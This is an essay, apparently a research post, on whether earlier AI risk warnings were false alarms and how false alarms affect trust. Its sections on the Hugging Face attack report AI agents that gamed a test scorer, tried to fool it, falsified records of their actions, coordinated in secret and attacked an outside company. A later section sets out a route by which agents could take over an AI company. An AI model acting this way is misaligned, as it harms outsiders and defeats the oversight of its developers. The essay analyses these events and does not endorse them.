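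We can only score forecasts about the years before superintelligence, such as when AI will pass a certain test, automate a certain kind of research or break out of a certain kind of restriction. Someone who did well on these would have shown that they understand how AI develops, which is a good reason to listen to them about the next few years. It is a weaker reason to trust their view of superintelligence, because a person can predict when AI will gain each new ability without knowing which one would cause a disaster.

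## Whether earlier warnings about AI were false alarms

At a *New York Times* conference in late 2024, Kevin Roose told a panel of technologists that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. He said people were starting to discount their predictions because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". He may have been right about how people were reacting, but the world's survival is evidence against the advocates only if they had said that those particular systems would end it.

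### Four things that people count as warnings

Some warnings predict an event by a certain time. In 2023, Hinton said he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. Nobody can say he was wrong until 2043, but by the end of 2024 critics were accusing him of crying wolf. In 2016 he had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists. That failed forecast counts against his sense of timing, though it had nothing to do with catastrophe.

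Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a stated probability, which one decade without a catastrophe would not refute.

Other people call for a precaution because harm is possible, or propose a rule that determines which developers must take it, without making a prediction. A shepherd who shuts the gate every evening in case a wolf comes has not made a mistake on the evenings when none does. Critics who judge such requests by whether harm followed show outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what people knew when they made it.

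| Kind of warning | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | AI smarter than people by 2043 | The date passes and it has not happened |
| Stated probability | More than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | A poor score over many such estimates |
| Call for precaution | A six-month pause in training | Its cost outweighed its likely benefit, on what people knew then |
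| Proposed rule | Audits for models above a certain size | It burdens harmless models or misses dangerous ones |

Critics who say that the record is full of failed predictions rarely quote one. An open appeal on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false turned up no clear example. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and many of them probably worried about AI already, so it may have missed some. Still, most of the cases that critics do cite are calls for precaution and proposed rules rather than predictions.

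### Railways and the Large Hadron Collider

Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on Roose's panel, said that people had at some point considered everything from trains to electricity to be the end of the world.

Nobody credible seems to have said that trains threatened the human race. Some Victorian doctors did speculate in medical journals that the jolting and speed injured passengers' brains, causing a "railway madness" that might stay hidden until the victim turned violent. Newspapers spread the alarm, and by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. The precaution cost very little, and the epidemic never came. This was a false alarm that experts helped to raise, but their fear was for the passengers. Railways did kill many people in collisions and other accidents, which the worry about madness did nothing to prevent.

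The fear of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is closer to the fear of AI because it did concern the end of the world. In 2008, a few months before the collider started, a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. He had a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, had physicists review the danger and published their reasons for dismissing it. The main one was that cosmic rays, some with far more energy than the collider can produce, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Apart from the reviews and the court case, nobody spent much on the danger. The collider has now run for years without any such disaster.

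Specialists were calm about the collider and could explain why: cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for billions of years without harm. Many AI specialists are alarmed, and those who aren't have no comparable evidence that superintelligence would be harmless. The railway doctors show that experts can be alarmed and wrong, but the collider is a poor precedent for dismissing a danger that the relevant experts have not been able to rule out.

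### The Y2K date fault

Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail, that planes would crash and even that nuclear missiles would launch themselves. The fault was real, and engineers could see its effects by setting a computer's clock forward. They disagreed about how much damage it would do if nobody fixed it.

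Programmers had been working on the Year 2000 computer problem for more than a decade by the time the press took an interest. A common estimate puts the worldwide cost at about 300 billion dollars. An international centre backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress, and the United States and Russia cooperated so that neither would mistake a computer error for a nuclear attack. Governments were fairly confident before 1 January 2000. There were scattered faults that day but no disaster, and many people concluded that the whole thing had been a panic.

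New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether repairs had removed the Y2K danger or the danger had never existed. More effective repairs make the people who demanded them look sillier. Telling the two cases apart requires an estimate of what would have happened without the repairs, and the closest evidence comes from places that made few of them.

Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on Y2K repairs than the United States or Britain, and they too had only minor trouble. So did many small businesses and American schools that had not finished their repairs. Defenders of the spending answer that some of these places relied less on computers, received software that manufacturers had already corrected elsewhere, and could fix small failures as they appeared. These things probably helped, but if whole countries could wait and see what broke, a good part of the 300 billion dollars must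 have bought very little. Repairs to banks and telephone networks may have averted enough of the loss to pass the break-even rule, while the search through ordinary office machines averted hardly any.

People who warn about AI sometimes cite Y2K to explain why the disasters they predicted didn't happen. The comparison doesn't fit most past warnings. Y2K had a known repair, and programmers carried it out. Anyone who claims that a warning about AI prevented a disaster has to name both the disaster and the repair.

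### Apocalypse as a habit

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. He cites a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, and writers of the early 1970s who thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people. It now has 8 billion. He also cites a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, whereas COVID-19 killed 7 million over three years.

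The pandemic is a strange example of a false alarm, because it began within about a year of the warning, although the warning somewhat overstated the toll. The figure of 7 million covers only the deaths that governments recorded, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years. The famine warnings are harder to judge, because new varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests over the following decades. As with Y2K, some of the danger may have disappeared because people worked to prevent it.

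Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes a more careful version of the argument. Civilisation has outlasted predictions of disaster from nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and other causes, so people seem to want more technological apocalypses than there are. The number of these predictions, and the similar ways they spread, suggest that something other than the merits of each case is driving them.

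Palladium dates the habit to the end of the First World War, which contradicts Guo's remark about trains. In the age of railways and electric light, the closest equivalent was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out, which the public ignored. After 1918, nearly every commentator in the West began to fear that war with ever stronger weapons would destroy civilisation. This fear produced popular movements and helped bring about the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships.

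The pattern gives people a reason to distrust their own alarm. If they tend to expect a technological apocalypse whatever the facts, the popularity of the idea that AI will cause one is weak evidence that it will. But Palladium accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction needs to be evaluated separately. For example, civilisation survived despite the fears of the 1920s and 1930s, but the writers who expected more destructive weapons were correct, and some foresaw the bombing of cities. By 1945 there were nuclear weapons, which Lewis himself regards as a real threat to human existence.

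The list also has a built-in bias, because no one would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction. Anyone alive to check will find that all such predictions have failed, whether the risk was tiny or large.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was worried that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles, impersonations, spam and phishing messages. It did not mention extinction. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. People often cite this as the original false alarm about AI and say that the company thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release,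 but the fear OpenAI described was fairly modest.

Many language researchers disliked the decision. The next day, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, which teaches people to use AI, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He set out the case for releasing the model because he thought that side had received too little thoughtful attention, but he did not claim to know what OpenAI should have done.

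OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first public version was 8 per cent of the size of the full one. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI's announcement of the full model, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism. But readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next largest version, which made the company more willing to release it.

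GPT-2 itself was probably a false alarm, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI reported the lack of misuse on the day it released the full model, so the finding covers only the nine months when the public had the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI expected the problems of large models to "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and it had never claimed that the danger would peak with GPT-2. People have since used more capable models for every harmful purpose on the company's original list. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of harm but expected it from too early a model. Its caution also did little damage, because researchers waited only nine months for a model that, OpenAI said at the time, some of them could have reproduced.

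### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, made a much larger request. It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Companies and independent experts would use that time to write safety rules that outsiders could audit.

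The signatories phrased their greatest fears as questions, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They said that AI could pose profound risks and that it was time for outside review and limits on computing power. They did not give a date for a disaster or say that GPT-4 or its successor would cause one. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said they assumed that AI able to compete with the best humans at almost any task was possible and would come sooner than many expected. They added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

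The laboratories did not pause. They went on to train systems far more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed in the next three years. This would refute a claim that the next model would be fatal, but not the argument for taking time to write safety rules before the dangerous models came.

A better criticism is that nobody could say how much the pause would have achieved. The organisers conceded that the coordination they wanted would take longer than six months. They hoped the pause would get rival companies talking and "channel the political will" for regulation. That might have happened, but the companies might instead have spent the six months preparing larger training runs. A burdensome precaution with an unknown effect may not be worth taking even when the danger is real, and a critic could make this argument in 2023 without waiting to see whether a catastrophe followed.

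People were still asking for a slowdown in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for one, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. They had seen three more years of progress than the people who signed the 2023 request, and they were asking their own employers to give something up.

### Rules that begin at a low threshold

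Regulators need a way to decide which models to worry about before anyone has used them. Many proposals rely on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. Scott Alexander had these proposals in mind when he described people panicking at 10²³ calculations, then at 10²⁴, and then at 10²⁵.

One of the lowest thresholds came from The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance. In September 2023 it published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, a plan for the European Union's AI Act with heavier duties for more powerful models. One category, starting at 10²³ calculations, covered models that The Future Society thought could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Their developers would have needed outside audits and strict security, and would have had to promise to pause or withdraw any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy".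 In July 2023, Meta had released a model above that threshold, Llama 2 70B, for people to download and run themselves.

The critics have a good case here. Putting Llama 2, which was already on thousands of computers, into a category of possible existential risks was a claim about that model, and nothing in its later history supports the claim. Critics also allege that StopAI, a protest group, once warned that any model above 10²³ calculations could cause sudden extinction, demanded the deletion of all such models, and later removed the warning from its website. If that is true, it may be the clearest example of crying wolf in the debate, although StopAI is on the fringe of it.

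One reason to set a threshold well below the point of danger is that better methods reduce the calculations needed to reach a given ability. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ calculations with present methods, and that better methods halve the number needed each year. After ten years, developers can reach the same ability with about a thousandth as many calculations (1/2¹⁰), or roughly 10²⁴. A fixed threshold must therefore start at about 10²⁴ to cover the dangerous model ten years later, and it will cover many harmless models in the meantime.

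The higher thresholds that governments chose have the same difficulty. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute by the end of 2028. A developer can spend a lot of computing power on a harmless model, and a small model can be dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using compute only as an initial filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the people who drafted such rules described the thresholds as an imperfect place to start, and critics called them arbitrary.

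Any filter of this kind is designed to raise some false alarms, much as a smoke detector goes off for burnt toast. These are tolerable if the follow-up is light, for example if a developer only has to notify the government and run some tests. The Future Society attached heavy duties to a low threshold, which is likely to make a filter unpopular.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, as OpenAI had done with one of its own models seven years earlier. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to a limited group of organisations so that defenders would have a chance to repair the flaws first.

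This warning was about an ability, so the organisations with access could test it by checking whether the flaws were real. It is much harder to establish whether the restriction prevented any attacks, because few would have followed either if defenders used the time well or if the danger was slight. By September Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and a similar model, Mythos 5.1. CBS News reports that Anthropic described them as having the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released.

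In July, models from another company broke into a real business without anyone telling them to. This does not prove that people would have misused Mythos Preview, but it makes it hard to argue that the worry about such abilities was invented. Before then, someone who remembered GPT-2 could have taken the concern about Mythos Preview for another false alarm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) discussed the attack in the context of years of warnings by AI safety researchers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own. Both reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, but investigators later found a stranger reason for the attack.

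Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

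An oversight in the test's design had given many of these agents impossible tasks. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automatic scorer to disqualify them for cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had apparently never built a check for this kind of cheating into the scorer, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night.

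The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that the others could learn from the result. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined. Most of this falsification was aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt wrote in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

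OpenAI controlled what the investigators saw and could remove confidential material before publication. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where its report notes otherwise. Because there was so much to read, the investigators left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some judgement calls partly to avoid discouraging companies from allowing outside investigations. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, or a separate attack in which agents took over some of OpenAI's own systems.

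### What the attack confirms

The attack confirms that AI agents can harm outsiders through actions that nobody authorised. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the agents had acted without human involvement, that nobody had intended the attack, and that it had done real damage. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised the attack was outside their task. They were pursuing a badly specified goal, a good score, at the expense of what their developers wanted. Russell had described this fault to the Senate three years earlier.

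The HuggingFace hack was not an isolated incident. CBS News reports that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed smaller cases in which their models had reached outside networks during tests, and that researchers found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI's agents on an obscure German wiki, going back to May. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus says he expects more incidents of this type. He has argued for years that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, so he is unlikely to be advertising for them.

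Some people blame the humans involved rather than the AI. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, points out that humans rented the servers, designed the experiment and decided to keep running it. They also missed the signs. On 5 July, while dealing with another problem, OpenAI's security team wiped an earlier message board that it did not know existed. Thomas is right about who was responsible, but this hardly counts against the warnings. The people who gave them had always said that companies would build systems they could not properly control, and carelessness is one way that happens.

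OpenAI called the attack a warning shot, a term for a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger to be real. The attack was harmful and survivable, but it is less clear that it showed a larger danger. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to pass a test. Most of their activity stopped within about five days, in many cases because their runs ended. Nobody has reported that they tried to seize money or weapons, or that they could have kept going if OpenAI had wanted to shut them down. A system able to threaten humanity would need to do much more than this, and to pursue a goal that lasted beyond a test.

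Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases involved single agents altering a test or looking at the answers, while this one involved over a thousand agents working together on projects that outlasted any one of them. She thinks the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

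Her 50 per cent is an impression of how much of the distance has been covered, not a probability, and it is hard to use because the second half can be much harder than the first. Readers of her essay asked how a takeover would happen. One listed possible routes, from engineered germs to a sudden coup by robots, and thought that most of them would not be available within six months. Another wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for a system that was trying very hard to complete its task. That may have been the system's motive, but it would have made little difference to Hugging Face.

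Cotra later explained the route she had in mind. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, then bring newer and more capable models into it, and gradually gain control of the company as its staff handed over more of their work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. Each stage after the first would work only if people failed to notice or act for much longer than OpenAI did in July.

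She did put a date on the first stage. At the end of August 2026 she wrote that the leading agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within six months, or by the end of February 2027. To check the prediction, someone would have to devise a safe way to test for the ability, since a hidden operation that succeeded might not be noticed.

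## What false alarms do to listeners and to those who warn

If tests in March 2027 show that AI agents still can't set up the kind of hidden operation that Ajeya Cotra predicted, some people will take her next warning less seriously. Psychologists call this weaker response to warnings after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. In Aesop's fable, two false alarms are enough to keep the whole village at home. Researchers have found a weaker effect in real people, and some have found none.

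The prospect of losing an audience also affects whether and how people warn others. Someone who expects blame for a false alarm may keep quiet about a real danger, and someone who expects to be ignored may be tempted to exaggerate.

### Electric shocks and icy roads

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, described the best-known early experiments in his 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that every false alarm reduced the credibility of the warning. But people who trust a siren less can still go down to the cellar when it sounds, because going takes so little effort.

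LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured what people did as well as what they believed. Their laboratory experiment had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. On each of a series of imaginary nights, participants saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they didn't and the roads froze. A computerised aid recommended salting whenever the probability of frost passed a threshold, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often its recommendations were false alarms.

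The same press release, on PR Newswire, compares two of the groups. In one, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, or 64 per cent. In the other, 38 of 56 were, or 68 per cent, and these participants trusted the advice less and were less likely to follow it. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though they described the effect as moderate. Hardly anyone could notice a difference of four percentage points, so the participants may have been reacting to the number of alarms, which was 11 higher in the second group.

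A slightly lower false alarm rate had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice or decided well. A very low rate made their decisions worse, possibly because an aid that rarely raises a false alarm has to give no warning on many doubtful nights, some of which turn out to be icy. Telling people the probability of frost made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

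### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings allow a test outside the laboratory. About three-quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to explain tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. After they allowed for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and the length of the advance warning, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average).

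This is the most worrying result in the literature, and it held under several definitions of the areas and the period. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties without observing what people did when the siren sounded. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways that are hard to allow for, such as how many homes have somewhere safe to shelter.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households between 2008 and 2010 in counties that had had a tornado or a warning. They usually called within a month, and completed 804 interviews about 17 weather events. The county's actual false-alarm ratio helped predict whether people had taken protective action, which fits what Simmons and Sutter found, but it did not predict how common people thought false alarms were.

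Lost trust would be a strange explanation for that, because people can't resent false alarms they haven't noticed. The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning proved false, or publicise its false alarm ratio. Perhaps people pick up habits from their neighbours without counting false alarms themselves, or perhaps the ratio is a proxy for something else about the county. The survey also had a response rate of only 11 per cent, and people over 65 were overrepresented, making up 31 per cent of those interviewed but 13 per cent of the population in those counties.

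Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, but so were people who believed the alerts were accurate. These two results are hard to reconcile, unless people who follow the weather closely give higher numbers to everything.

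The study's measure of false alarms could have hidden a real effect. About 30 per cent of the participants lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. A county with only two or three warnings could easily have that record by chance, and residents would learn little from it about what to expect.

Trainor and colleagues reported that much of the earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect, while several newer studies had found one. Lim and colleagues cite LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment as strong evidence against the effect, although LeClerc and Joslyn presented it as evidence for one. The experiment partly supports both readings, because people complied less when there were more false alarms but did not comply more when there were slightly fewer. A moderate cry-wolf effect is probably real in some settings, but none of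 these studies found people ignoring warnings altogether, as Aesop's villagers did.

### What people count as a false alarm

Trainor and colleagues also asked people to define a false alarm. About 41 per cent described a reasonable forecast that didn't come true, for example because the storm weakened or changed course. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given. Some of these people meant honest mistakes, but one said the forecasters "lied to us". Another 8.5 per cent could not define the term.

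These answers match the two meanings of "crying wolf". People who thought of false alarms as unjustified also tended to say they were more frequent, though the correlation was weak. Frequent false alarms may make people suspicious, or suspicious people may notice more of them. Either way, a forecaster might keep more trust by explaining afterwards why a warning was reasonable than by staying silent.

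### The cost of missing a wolf

A lookout can raise fewer false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but will then miss more wolves. American forecasters raised their threshold for tornado warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. False alarms fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of and the time people had to take cover. Kevin Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. In an earlier paper, he and Daniel Sutter had found that the benefit of fewer false alarms was about equal to the harm of missing more tornadoes, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by raising or lowering its threshold.

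Whether a village should prefer a lookout who warns more readily depends on the size of the cry-wolf effect. Suppose a nervous lookout warns of 90 per cent of wolves and a stricter one warns of 60 per cent. The strict lookout raises few false alarms, so the villagers answer 80 per cent of his calls and meet 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of the wolves. If they answer 60 per cent of the nervous lookout's calls, they meet 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 per cent, so he is the better choice even though they trust him less. The strict lookout is better only if they answer fewer than about 53 per cent of the nervous lookout's calls. This calculation leaves out the effort wasted on false alarms, which would count in the strict lookout's favour.

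Failing to warn of a real danger also damages trust. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and two colleagues in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. Participants whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Participants whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, because they no longer trusted forecasts of a safe season. Experts who assure the public that AI poses no danger could therefore also lose credibility if they are wrong.

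### From tornadoes to AI

None of these studies was about AI, and the resemblance is limited. A tornado warning comes true or fails within about an hour, and a resident of Oklahoma may hear many of them. Hinton's 2023 forecasts won't be due until 2043. The slow feedback may protect people who warn about AI, since nobody can yet say they were wrong. It may also hurt them. About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, which reminds people why the siren exists, but no warning of a full-scale AI catastrophe has been confirmed in that way. The attack on Hugging Face did confirm some of the smaller warnings.

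The two kinds of warning also differ in who has to act. Someone who hears a siren can decide alone to shelter in the bathroom for twenty minutes, whereas people who warn about superintelligence are asking governments and companies for laws or slower development. A legislator who fully trusts the warning may still not find enough votes to pass a law.

JungKyu Rhys Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornadoes in a region used to them may not predict how they would respond to an unprecedented dam failure. In July 2020, a siren and a recorded voice in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people, announced that the dam upstream had failed. Residents fled or prepared to die. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else came. One resident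 said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

Yet the local centre for older people says the false alarms left it better prepared to evacuate. Reactions were also mixed in Hawaii, where in January 2018 the authorities mistakenly warned of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct the error. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier to take precautions next time. Both cases involve a catastrophe that had never happened there, so they are closer to AI risk than tornado warnings are. But the false alarms were technical errors, so they provide little evidence about how people react when an expert's considered judgement turns out to be wrong.

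A warning can also stay credible for a long time without a disaster to vindicate it. Activists have warned of nuclear war for decades, and many people still take them seriously although it hasn't happened. This is limited evidence about other warnings, because nuclear weapons visibly exist and people tend to forget the campaigns that faded away.

Unlike the National Weather Service, people who warn about AI are separate individuals with different views, but the public tends to treat them as the single boy in the fable. If a protest group makes a wild claim, a cautious researcher may lose some credibility for it.

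### People who keep quiet

In *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, Katja Grace suspects that people who see real risks from AI are afraid to say so in case they use up their movement's credibility before the next danger. Several people have asked her whether researchers cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. She was tempted to say that nobody had, but she thinks this answer makes things worse because it accepts that even one mistaken warning would be shameful. If people get only one chance to raise an alarm, they will save it for a danger that nobody could deny.

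Caviola, Coleman and colleagues tested this fear in *Crying wolf* (2024), using ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would appear within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending 10 billion dollars on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions, but if the virus never appeared, the money would be wasted.

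This warning is easy to justify by the break-even rule. If the virus would kill two million people, the vaccine saves 100,000 lives on average (5 per cent of two million) at 100,000 dollars each, before counting the economic damage. Caviola and colleagues told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would be anonymous. They assured both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90 respectively.

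The fear was greater when the danger was unlikely. In another study, 539 Americans imagined warning of a storm that had either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. They rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to make the warning anonymous. A further study asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about warning of two risks from advanced AI, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but more moderate. The two risks were equally important to prepare for.

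| Average rating | Unlikely, severe danger | Likely, smaller danger |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay for anonymity (storm) | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| Fear of blame (storm) | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| AI researchers' worry about criticism | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to pay for anonymity in both versions of the storm. Caviola and colleagues also asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine writing a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue. The policymakers too preferred anonymity more when the loss was unlikely but large, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

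These are fairly small differences in answers to hypothetical questions. Nobody in the virus study actually gave up a career or income, and even those who would have to warn in public were, on average, slightly more willing than not. The AI researchers reported how much criticism would worry them, not whether they had stayed silent. So the studies give good evidence that fear of blame discourages warnings about unlikely disasters, but they don't show how many warnings about AI have been withheld.

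*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the attempt to stop the Large Hadron Collider, similarly argues that a particle physicist with private doubts about the collider's safety might fear for their career, and would then have nothing to gain and much to lose by objecting in public. The argument is hypothetical and doesn't identify any physicist who kept quiet. The cosmic-ray evidence for the collider's safety also doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Where such evidence is missing, as it is for superintelligence, calm among specialists is less reassuring if sounding alarmed would harm them. Equally, people in an organisation devoted to AI safety may find it awkward to say that they are not worried.

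Caviola and colleagues found people more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one doing so and when the danger was speculative. Someone who points at an asteroid that others can see takes little risk, but someone whose warning rests on a long chain of argument has to ask listeners to trust their judgement. Once a few confident or thick-skinned people have spoken, others find it easier to join them, and the researchers' simulation suggested that this could set off a cascade of warnings. Hinton may have had that effect on AI researchers. But a cascade makes the number of people giving a warning harder to interpret, because those who join later may have shared the worry all along or may be following the crowd.

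Caviola and colleagues suggest a system that would let experts give warnings anonymously, with their reasons and some information about their expertise. This would remove much of the personal risk of warning. But anonymity would make it harder to keep the full record of each person's forecasts that Grace wants, unless the system gave every expert a permanent pseudonym. Institutions could also regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including the unlikely ones, so that an expert who mentions a 1 per cent danger is only answering a question.

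### Outcome bias

The people who fear blame are right to expect it. Critics who condemned the 2023 pause letter because no catastrophe followed were showing outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result. A dice game shows the same error. Suppose a player wins $10 if a die lands on four and otherwise pays $1. The bet is good because the player gains an average of (10 − 5)/6 dollars, or about 83 cents, per throw. But the player loses five times out of six, and a friend who sees only the loss may call the bet foolish.

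Caviola and colleagues found this bias in judgements of warnings. Participants thought a decision to warn was less justifiable when the danger did not occur than when it did, even though the outcome came after the decision. The participants included judges and lawyers, whose work requires them to judge conduct by what people could have known at the time.

Listeners who can't check the reasoning behind a warning can reasonably judge the expert partly by what happens next, though they learn very little this way if the expert gave the danger only a 5 per cent chance. Outcomes are an even poorer guide when a precaution succeeds, as with the Y2K repairs, because it prevents the harm that would have justified the warning.

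In another study by Caviola and colleagues, participants rated someone whose warning had not come true as more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had stated how likely the danger was. The villagers in Woods's parable give the boy no such credit for saying "5 per cent", so Woods may be too pessimistic about them.

### Exaggerating on purpose

If listeners will discount warnings anyway, making the warnings louder can seem sensible. *Should we cry “wolf”?* considers whether to do this, using the example of a wolf the size of a chihuahua, which is unlikely to do serious damage. The post, whose writer admits to being confused, lists arguments on each side without choosing between them.

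One argument for shouting about a chihuahua-sized wolf is that villagers who ignore it will find it easier to ignore one the size of a corgi, then a sheepdog, then a full-grown wolf. Shouting could also be useful because anyone who comes will get some practice, and if nobody comes, the shepherds can cite the failure when they ask for a proper defence. A third argument is that an advanced wolf might be able to pretend to be small.

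On the other hand, villagers who hear "wolf" imagine a large one, so if they find a small one, they will conclude that the shepherds lied. The shepherds may not even be sure that the animal is a wolf rather than something harmless. It might be better to let it bite someone's fingers, after which the villagers would believe in wolves without being told.

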